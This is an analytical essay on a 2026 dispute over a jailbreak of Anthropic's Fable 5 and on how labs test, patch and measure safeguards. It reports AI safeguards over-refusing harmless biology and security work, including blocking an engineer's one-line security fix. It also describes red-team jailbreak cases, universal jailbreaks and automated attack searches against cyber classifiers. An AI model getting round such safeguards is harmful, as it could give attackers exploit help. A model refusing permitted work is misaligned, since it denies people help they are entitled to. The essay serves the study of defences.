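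Anthropic's description changed somewhat during June. Its June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that the model had identified. On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. This addition was important because Amazon's concerns centered on such demonstrations, according to people familiar with those concerns cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams often use these "proofs of concept" to understand and fix a flaw, but an attacker can use one as a starting point.

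Anthropic then tested whether less capable models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 were among the models that identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested reproduced the exploit demonstration, and Anthropic lists eight of them, including Kimi K2.7 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the specific output in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

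The test is weaker evidence about the technique itself. When every model can complete a task, the task is too easy to show how the models differ. A more useful test would apply the same technique to harder software and check whether Fable 5 finds serious flaws that the weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its post doesn't describe a test like this or give the number of attempts behind the comparison.

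Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gave a much more alarming account, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Neither Anthropic's account nor Moussouris's supports this. As Kahn (2026) noted in Fortune, Mythos stood out because it could find several vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack by itself, and the jailbreak Moussouris described did not unlock that ability.

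### The repair and the return

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the first talks ended two days later without a deal. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many AI security experts consider impossible for now.

Mythos 5 came back first, on June 26, when Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The license exemption restricted access to named organizations and their employees. It didn't cover Fable 5, which still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA on June 27. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1 and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms soon after.

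To patch Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the government to retrain a classifier to detect and block the behavior described in Amazon's report. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead.

Opus 4.8, the fallback model, was one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit demonstration. So some users whose requests the new classifier blocked could have received much the same help from Opus 4.8. The patch mainly keeps Fable 5 from doing this kind of work, which makes sense as a precaution against what Fable 5 could do on a harder target, but much less sense as a response to the output that Amazon reported.

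Anthropic reports that the new classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time. When an attempt gets through, the model may give some information, though Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing center, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong".

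The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts, the old classifier's block rate on the same attempts, or how much the wording varied between them. The figure also doesn't measure how many harmless requests the classifier blocks, which matters a lot because the technique looks so much like ordinary programming. A classifier that blocked every request to repair code would score 100% on this measure and make the model nearly useless to programmers.

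Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags, but Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives some idea of the effect. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the relaunched model solved 54.8% of tasks on the first attempt, down roughly 10 percentage points from June. Opus 4.8, which was now answering Fable 5's blocked requests, scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 lost about half its lead. Its scores on other kinds of professional work hardly changed, which fits Mercor's view that the classifier caused the drop.

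Even before the repair, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 fairly often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index before launch. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned, some users complained that it was refusing basic biology questions as well as restricting coding. The June repair targeted cybersecurity, and Anthropic didn't replace the biology classifier until August.

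### How serious was the bypass?

The government treated the report as credible from the start. The Miami Herald reported that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the administration, called the source "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". In the June 12 letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

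An administration official also told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they hadn't passed the bar set by Mythos. This partly answers Anthropic's comparison test. On this view, the danger was in the abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards, regardless of what the researchers had extracted so far. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes similar reasoning from the administration, that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, so could foreign adversaries. That is a good reason to test the technique on harder targets quickly, but it doesn't show that anyone had reached the dangerous abilities.

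The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had given so many organizations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

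Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the response disproportionate. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one such bypass, and said that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop new model releases. Outside testers regularly find some kind of jailbreak in every major model, so this is a strong argument against treating any bypass as grounds for a recall, but a weaker one against a temporary pause while someone checks how far a particular bypass goes.

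Many security researchers took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter calling for an end to the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders needed these abilities. Moussouris acknowledged that colleagues who signed had not read Amazon's report. Without reading it, they could still judge how useful the blocked work is to defenders, but they were poorly placed to judge how much this jailbreak would help an attacker.

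Anthropic accepted that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard, though only within the safety margin. Moussouris denied that it was a bypass at all, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. But as Kahn noted, the model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses. Whether the work counts as defense depends on what the user does next, which a classifier can't detect.

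Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figures suggest the first prediction was too strong, at least for the reported technique. The second held up better. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the repaired guardrails "trip over defensive work and fall back to weaker models".

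CNAS blamed the lack of an agreed process. On June 26, before the controls were lifted, it noted that the severity of the bypass was still in dispute two weeks after the government had acted. A standing process might have produced an independent test before the shutdown. It probably wouldn't have repaired the mistrust between the two sides, but it would have given them independent evidence to discuss, not just each other's assurances.

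Senator Mark Warner said that restricting exports of advanced models might sometimes be justified, but he wanted clear rules and consistent standards. The order's legal basis was also uncertain. An export control expert cited by Dawn said the Commerce Department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Other experts noted that users access these models remotely, which export regulations don't control. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

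### Could Anthropic have acted sooner?

Officials say Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the report seriously, while Anthropic's side says the company was never given a real chance. The table combines accounts, nearly all from unnamed people, in Axios, Fox Business and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

| Disputed point | Government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| When talks began on June 12 | Officials spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model | The government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes |
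| What Anthropic knew about the threat | Officials had raised a specific jailbreak, and the company brushed it off | Officials gave no details in the first call |
| How Anthropic responded | It said at the outset that this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing | It never refused to fix anything |
| The decision to launch | Anthropic knew someone could jailbreak the model and released it anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |

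The two sides also describe the demand differently. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. The source close to Anthropic in Fox Business describes only a request to take Fable 5 down. Even if Anthropic had the option of a fix, 90 minutes was far too little time to retrain and test a classifier. The repair took until June 30, with the government's help.

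Anthropic could have paused access much sooner. It took the models offline within five hours of the letter arriving, so it could presumably have done the same on Friday morning, or whenever it first read Amazon's report. It might also have found a temporary measure, such as sending many more coding requests to Opus 4.8 while it investigated. Neither side has said whether they discussed this.

It isn't publicly known how long Anthropic had the report before the order. Kahn wrote on June 15 that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted the company, and Herrera and Nolan say only "promptly". Since Amazon was testing the released model, the gap was probably three days at most. Anthropic complained on June 12 that the government had given it only "verbal evidence", but confirmed in the same statement that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. So it knew roughly what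 the problem was by that evening, even if officials hadn't explained it.

CNAS writes that the order came after Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access". The timeline supports that, but it doesn't show that Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. Nobody can check this, and the NSA's earlier push for export controls is a reason to doubt it.

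Anthropic has since promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also agreed to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to let officials test new safeguards. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

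These promises might not prevent a repeat of the dispute. Anthropic still considers Amazon's finding minor, so a similar report would fall well below the level at which the company has promised to act immediately. The government could again see it as an emergency, unless the two sides first agree on how to score such reports.

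## Do the fixes stop the next attack?

Anthropic's retrained classifier for Fable 5 stops more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported. This is good evidence that Anthropic repaired the reported weakness, but it doesn't show that the next attacker will fail. A lab that announces a fix could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could mislead |
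|---|---|---|
| The reported attack no longer works | Someone reruns the original attack on the complete, final system, across many harmful tasks | The attack may fail only because it makes the model too confused to do the task |
| Variants of the attack no longer work | People or programs that had no part in the fix rework the attack and try again | Variants written by the lab may look too much like the ones it trained on |
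| New attacks cost more to find | Testers of similar skill, with the same access, start from scratch before and after the fix, and someone records how long they take | Testers improve with practice, and labs change how much testers can see |

A fix can stop the reported attack completely and still do little against variants. In the rapid-response experiments, even the best filter was much less effective against altered attacks than against familiar ones.

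The claim about the effort needed to find a new jailbreak matters most, because a determined attacker whose jailbreak stops working will look for another. It is also the hardest to test. A lab can rerun a saved attack at any time, but to measure the effort a new one takes, it needs skilled people willing to start from scratch.

### An unconfirmed fix for GPT-5.5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's cyber safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak made the model produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model works as an agent.

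OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. The fix may have worked, but the public has no independent evidence that it stopped even the reported attack. A short delay to the launch would presumably have let the institute repeat the test on a working version.

OpenAI reported better results from its other outside testers. Later configurations of the cyber safeguards held up better against strategies the testers had already used, and the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak they had found. In biology, persistent experts could get the model itself to give unsafe answers, but the safety reasoner, the slower model that reviews suspicious exchanges, identified the high-priority cases.

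These results are useful, but they cover only known attacks that someone had verified and rated as severe, so they leave out lower-rated findings and any that nobody could reproduce. They also come from separate campaigns, so they don't show whether the institute's own jailbreak still worked at launch.

### Two results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI published much more detail about GPT-5.6 in July. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 80 years. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak from this search on the CyberGym benchmark, where each task could take hundreds of steps.

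| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak, for comparison | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, against the initial safeguards | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after further mitigations | 0% |

The run with blocking switched off matters because some jailbreaks make a model's work worse, which would keep their success rate low however weak the safeguards were. This one lowered the model's performance by less than a percentage point, so the safeguards must explain nearly all of the fall to 10.0%, and the later mitigations the fall to 0%. OpenAI ran both the attack and the retest itself, but this is still unusually clear evidence that a particular jailbreak stopped working. OpenAI also used the 10.0% result to guide its wider work on the safeguards, so the attack may have helped it fix more than one weakness.

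By contrast, the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, often within hours. Between rounds, it reported jailbreaks for OpenAI to fix. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. The institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks even after OpenAI had dealt with the reported ones.

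Both results can be true because they concern different attacks. OpenAI measured whether one jailbreak survived mitigations designed with it in mind. The institute could look for any jailbreak, and its experts could adapt to OpenAI's latest changes. A search may also miss attacks much stronger than the best one it finds.

The institute expected *similar* jailbreaks, which suggests that OpenAI's repairs did not cover close variants of each attack. There is also no obvious sign that jailbreaking became harder, since experts took six hours to break GPT-5.5 and often took only hours to break GPT-5.6. However, the institute's testers had probably learned from their earlier attempts, so the safeguards could have improved without increasing the time needed to break them.

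OpenAI also describes the two sets of outside findings differently. It says it mitigated everything the four private red-teaming organizations found before launch, but says only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the institute reported. The difference may just be loose wording, but OpenAI reports a 0% success rate for its own attacks after the fixes and gives no such figure for the institute's.

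### How much did the testers' access help?

Like OpenAI's private testers, the institute could follow the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the classifiers' decisions. Ordinary attackers can't see either, so someone attacking ChatGPT mostly has to guess why an attempt failed. The institute also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI has given the institute models with certain guardrails removed, and has switched off some protections so that testers could attack one part of the system at a time.

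An outsider would therefore probably need longer than the institute did, though how much longer is unclear. But there are far more real attackers, they don't have to finish before a launch date, and they can share what they find.

Labs learn more from a test when the testers have generous access, though the test is also harder to pass. If testers with full feedback find a weakness in an afternoon, the lab can fix it before outsiders find it through months of trial and error. But the testers' six hours is not an estimate of how long a criminal with an ordinary account would need.

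### What do hours of testing show?

Anthropic reported a much more reassuring result for its new classifiers in January 2026. Testers spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to break them. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

A simple model gives a sense of how much this result can rule out. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one for every *T* hours of work. The chance of finding none in 1,700 hours is

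*P*(none) = e^(−1,700/*T*)

This chance is 5% when *T* is about 570 hours, and lower for any smaller *T*. So if a universal jailbreak had taken these testers less than 570 hours on average, they would very probably have found one. Working full-time, one person would take about fourteen weeks to put in 570 hours, and a team of seven would take about two. Even on this reading, then, the classifiers might not stop a well-funded group for long.

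If the average had been six hours, as the GPT-5.5 test might suggest, the chance of finding nothing in 1,700 hours would be practically zero, so luck can't explain the gap between the two results. Anthropic's safeguards may well be stronger, but the tests also differed. Anthropic tested classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the institute attacked cyber safeguards, which have to let through a lot of legitimate work that looks like hacking. Anthropic also used a strict definition of a universal jailbreak, and the institute's specialists may be better at finding jailbreaks than the average tester.

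Hours are therefore a poor unit for comparing labs, and attempts are not much better. Anthropic's testers made about 116 attempts per hour, which suggests that many were small changes to earlier attempts rather than new ideas.

Automated attacks have since weakened assurances based on hours of human testing, because a program can keep searching long after people would have stopped.

Computing time is also hard to compare. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI estimates that one measured part of its automated search used 200,000 GPU-hours, compared with more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6. The Astra figure includes only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer automated attackers are more efficient, so a smaller total could still mean a more thorough search.

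The quality of a jailbroken model's answers matters as well as how long the jailbreak took to find. Some jailbreaks used against Anthropic's earlier classifiers cut the model's score on a benchmark of difficult science questions from 74% to as low as 32%, so an attacker using one of those would get much worse help. But the damage varied a lot between jailbreaks, and Anthropic thinks attackers could probably find new ones that preserve more of the model's ability. That worry is reasonable, because the best attack on GPT-5.6 hardly affected that model's score.

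### Retests since the summer

OpenAI's tests of Astra, which it released in September, come closer to covering all three claims. OpenAI ran the tests on the model and its safeguards together.

| What OpenAI tried on Astra | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports | None produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks |
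| Systematic variations on established attacks | None produced a successful exploit on the benchmark |
| Searches for new techniques | Found more jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, which OpenAI then mitigated |

The result for variants is encouraging, and better than anything OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and outsiders might have tried different changes. A successful exploit is also a strict measure, since a jailbreak that gave an attacker useful advice but no working exploit could have counted as a failure.

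Retraining the model made a large difference too. On a fixed set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, with no other safeguards running, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. A fixed set can show whether known attacks still work, but people looking for new jailbreaks won't limit themselves to it.

Four private organizations also attacked Astra and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to get the model to do things OpenAI's policies are meant to block, without making the model much worse at the task. The organizations could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's own testers, who did find new jailbreaks, could often also read the model's chain of thought and the internal policies. The two results aren't directly comparable, because some of the jailbreaks OpenAI's testers found might not have met the criteria set for the outside organizations.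 Still, the results suggest that whether outside testers find jailbreaks depends partly on how much the lab lets them see.

OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards doesn't include a jailbreak test by the UK institute, which had broken GPT-5.6 in every round. If the same team had attacked Astra with the same access and needed weeks instead of hours, that would have been strong evidence that new attacks had become harder to develop.

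AISI's later *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a realistic company network. The institute disabled the cyber safeguards, so the tests measured what an attacker might gain from a complete bypass, not how hard one would be to find. Both models solved the network, and a jailbreak that was tolerable on a weaker model could be dangerous on one that can break into a hardened network by itself.

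The newest results also show that models can become less resistant to jailbreaks. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in reporting that the company saw such regressions and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. He describes the problem as partly mitigated. Anthropic's statement that it had found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 is much weaker evidence than a retest, because it depends on how hard anyone has looked.

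### Is it worth patching one attack at a time?

There is a good case that patching attacks one at a time never ends. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models". An attacker needs only one jailbreak that works, so the defender has to block them all. The institute's repeated success against GPT-5.6 fits this view. Each patch may also block more harmless requests.

The bug bounty program 0DIN says that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalog worked on Fable 5 within hours of the model's release, and that it would probably have found more if Anthropic hadn't suspended access. 0DIN sells AI security services, so it benefits from a high count, and the count doesn't show whether any of the eleven could have got dangerous help past the classifiers. If labs are releasing new models that fail against known attacks, that is mainly an argument for collecting and retesting those attacks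 more thoroughly, and it doesn't show that fixing them is pointless.

The main reply is that a safeguard can reduce harm without being unbreakable. OpenAI doesn't expect to eliminate universal jailbreaks, but it wants them to take "considerable time and effort" to find. If serious misuse requires repeated help, as OpenAI expects, refusals and bans can interrupt it even when some answers get through.

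How much this slows an attacker depends on how long a jailbreak takes to find and how long it lasts. Suppose an attacker needs *H* hours to find a jailbreak and can then use it for *L* hours before the lab notices and patches it. If the attacker has to keep starting again, the share of time lost to searching is

*H* / (*H* + *L*)

| Time to find a jailbreak | Time before the lab stops it | Share of the attacker's time spent searching |
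|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 30 days | Under 1% |
| 60 hours | 30 days | About 8% |
| 6 hours | 12 hours | 33% |
| 60 hours | 12 hours | 83% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a slow patch helps so little. Making a safeguard take ten times longer to break hardly matters to an attacker who can use the jailbreak for a month, but it takes up most of the attacker's time if the lab can detect and stop the attack within half a day. This is a good reason to pay for the round-the-clock response teams that both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised, provided the teams can deploy a fix that quickly. Anthropic's retrained classifier took weeks, so a fast response would probably have to begin with account bans or temporary limits.

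Looking for a jailbreak can also expose the attacker, because most attempts fail, and a failed attempt may trigger a classifier and count against the account. OpenAI has also given its monitors more context for users it considers high-risk, so that they can catch misuse spread over several conversations. The institute's results don't show how well this works, because its testers had OpenAI's permission and so had much less reason than a criminal to worry about being detected.

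The reply has some weak points. The calculation above assumes that each attacker has to find their own jailbreaks, but one skilled person can find a jailbreak and share it with thousands of others, who then need almost no effort to use it. OpenAI's own threat model also includes attackers who take over a trusted user's account, or who split a harmful project into permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. An attacker who splits the work well may look like several harmless people.

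More capable models also weaken the argument that serious harm needs repeated help. When a person had to ask for each step of a cyberattack, the lab had dozens or hundreds of exchanges in which to notice. The institute's GPT-5.6 jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, so a single instruction could start much of that work. The model might finish before anyone reviewed the account, and a patch released the next day would be too late. For tasks like these, the lab needs monitors that can interrupt the model while it is working.

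On balance, patching individual attacks seems worthwhile, most clearly when a jailbreak is already public. Someone with little skill can copy a working prompt but may not be able to find a new one, so blocking the public one could stop many people even if it barely slows an expert. Patching is a much weaker defense against a well-funded group that can repeat the UK institute's work.

Labs could make the benefit of their fixes easier to judge by having the same outside team attack each major release under the same conditions, and by publishing how long the team took to find the first universal jailbreak. OpenAI has published one such figure, six hours for GPT-5.5, but for GPT-5.6 it said only that the jailbreaks often took hours. To show that new attacks have become harder, a series of exact times, with a note of what the testers could see, would be better evidence than any number of blocked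 old attacks.

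## What do the fixes cost ordinary users?

Nearly all of a lab's users have never tried a jailbreak, but a patch can still block their harmless requests, send them to a weaker model, or require them to prove who they are before they can do their jobs. A test showing that a jailbreak no longer works doesn't measure these effects.

### Why catching more attacks blocks more harmless requests

A classifier gives some harmless requests the same scores as harmful ones, because a question about how a toxin works looks much the same whoever asks it. To catch more harmful requests with the same classifier, the lab has to lower the score at which it blocks requests, which also blocks more harmless ones.

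A better classifier gives harmful and harmless requests scores that overlap less, so the lab can catch more attacks, block fewer harmless requests, or do some of both.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them are harmful. This table compares an older classifier at two settings with a better one. The traffic and the catch rates are hypothetical.

| Classifier | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Wrong blocks per harmful request caught |
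|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, lenient setting | 0.08% | 90 | 8,000 | 89 |
| Older, strict setting | 0.38% | 99 | 38,000 | 384 |
| Better, strict setting | 0.05% | 99 | 5,000 | 51 |

Making the older classifier stricter catches nine more harmful requests but blocks 30,000 more harmless ones, or about 3,300 for each additional harmful request caught. The ratio is so high because those nine are among the harmful requests that look most like harmless ones. The better classifier catches the same 99 harmful requests and blocks 33,000 fewer harmless ones. Even then, about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless, because harmful requests are so rare.

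Whether blocking one harmful request justifies wrongly blocking 384 harmless ones depends on what the harmful request could have led to. It probably does if the request was for help with a biological weapon, but it plainly doesn't if the request was for an offensive joke.

An average rate also doesn't show whether some users are wrongly blocked more often than others. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million requests are about biology or chemistry, and all the wrongly blocked requests are among them. The better classifier would then block 5% of those requests, and the older one 38%.

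### Anthropic's two rates

Anthropic reports rates of 0.38% and 0.05% for its earlier and later classifiers, and presents the change as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests. Both rates come from real traffic, but they measure different things, so the actual drop is probably smaller than 87%.

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that adding classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 from free and paid users of Claude.ai. The test used past traffic, so it did not measure the rate that users experienced, and the classifiers covered only chemical weapons.

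The second figure is the share of all queries that the later system flagged during its month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The system didn't block anything during the trial, so users didn't experience this rate either.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also gives a fairer comparison. The researchers rebuilt the older design and put its refusal rate on production traffic at 0.073%, so the new design's 0.050% is about a third lower. In the example above, wrong blocks would fall from 7,300 a day to 5,000. Different settings, rules and ways of counting presumably explain much of the gap between 0.073% and 0.38%.

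Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system blocks slightly more than they did, but it costs much less to run and seems to resist attacks better.

An earlier result shows more clearly that a lab can improve robustness and usefulness at once. Anthropic's first prototype, built to be as hard to break as possible, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. At that rate, the service in the example would turn away about 4.4 million requests a day. Anthropic then kept the same rules but improved the training method, adding a much longer list of harmless subjects and new blocking thresholds. Refusals fell to about 1.74%, and fewer of the saved attacks succeeded. The attackers had targeted the prototype, not its replacement, so the gain in robustness is less certain than the gain in usefulness.

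Larger classifiers and more training data also helped Anthropic catch more attacks at the same false positive rate. But larger classifiers cost more to run, which can lead to higher prices or slower answers for users. The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic puts the extra cost of the later two-stage system at roughly 1%.

### Fable 5 and biology

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions because its tests suggested the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere.

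Users noticed quickly. For Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a reporter asked Fable 5 how cancer misinformation spreads online and what some types of cancer are, and Claude switched to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Those questions clearly aren't weapons work, but many real research questions are harder to classify. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic also cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with bad intentions can describe dangerous work in the same terms as such research.

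Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The new version, announced on August 7, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

Fable 5 can now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it can give doctors and nurses more support with clinical work. It still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

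The 85% figure doesn't measure any loss of safety from the change. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't publish the share it catches. Anthropic also describes two changes at once, a classifier that better distinguishes harmless from dual-use requests and a boundary that lets more requests through. Without catch rates from before and after, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from each.

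By September, Anthropic was describing the result more narrowly. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the 85% figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medical questions, so the improvement is likely to be much smaller for working scientists than for students or patients.

According to that post, Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, designed proteins to attach to 12 different targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of its designs worked in outside laboratory tests, while Anthropic says 10 to 15% is typical for the field. Biologists using Fable 5.1 can't get this help, because the system sends such requests to an Opus model.

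When safeguards switch users to a fallback model, users lose more as the main model improves. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 29.0% and Fable 5 at 24.7%, a difference that could be noise. A Fable 5 user switched to Opus 5 for such work may therefore have lost very little. But Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, so a user switched from it to Opus 5 loses far more. Sometimes there is no fallback model. On one test of operating a computer, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a score of zero for every task that triggered its safeguards.

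### Fewer blocks or different rules?

A lab can also reduce false positives by deciding to allow something it used to block. After the June patch made Fable 5 flag routine coding more often, Anthropic updated its cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1. It told users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session.

Part of that reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Blocking such a request used to be correct but would now be a mistake. Anthropic's figure of 60% fewer false positives therefore doesn't show that the classifier makes 60% fewer errors. The distinction hardly matters to a programmer who just wants to work, but it matters a lot to anyone using the figure as evidence that classifiers are getting more accurate.

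Some security work still goes to the Opus models. This includes penetration testing (authorized attacks on a company's own systems), writing exploits, and scanning compiled programs for flaws.

### OpenAI's refusal scores

OpenAI publishes biology scores for several models that measure the trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals. The first two columns give the share of severe and dual-use requests that the model handled safely. The third gives the share of harmless requests, many of them about advanced biology, that it did not refuse.

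| Model | Severe requests | Dual-use requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 |

With each new model, the scores for severe and harmless requests moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 handled severe requests much more safely than GPT-5.2 but wrongly refused about 30% of harmless ones, twice the earlier rate. GPT-5.5 and Sol then accepted more harmless requests but became slightly less safe on severe ones. Astra was safer on severe requests but refused more harmless ones.

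The changes differed greatly in size. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, wrong refusals fell by 22 percentage points while safety on severe requests fell by only 0.3, so most of GPT-5.4's extra refusals did very little good. The loss on dual-use requests was larger, at nearly 3 points. From GPT-5.2 to Sol, the scores for severe and harmless requests both rose, and by Astra the scores for all three kinds of request were well above where they had started. OpenAI seems to have traded one kind of error for the other from release to release while slowly reducing both.

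Small differences in the table may not mean much. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts each score is based on. If the harmless set had about 100 prompts, the gap between Sol and Astra would be a single prompt.

The scores also leave out the classifiers around the model, which can block a user even when the model doesn't refuse. The third column therefore doesn't show what share of harmless biology questions get answered in practice. SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards running and found a false positive rate of 4.7%, about twice the 2.2% OpenAI found when it tested the model alone. The two tests used different questions, so the classifiers may not explain the whole gap.

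GPT-5.6 shows that the model's score can be misleading by itself. Sol refused far fewer harmless biology requests than GPT-5.5 did, but OpenAI released it with cybersecurity safeguards that block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that these could get in the way of harmless users and added a button for retrying a prompt on a less capable model. Someone using Sol for security work could easily have been blocked more often than before, despite its better biology score.

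A high robustness score can mislead, because a model that refuses everything is impossible to jailbreak. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, resisted 87.5% of OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A jailbreak score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model refuses harmless requests.

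### Complaints and the labs' reply

Security workers object that the blocked tasks are a normal part of their jobs. Katie Moussouris made this complaint about Fable 5 after its return in July, and the complaint has continued since Anthropic relaxed the rules. In November, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described a senior product engineer's attempt to secure their own product with Claude Code. Claude found a security issue that needed only a one-line fix, but when the engineer told it to go ahead, the safeguards stopped it.

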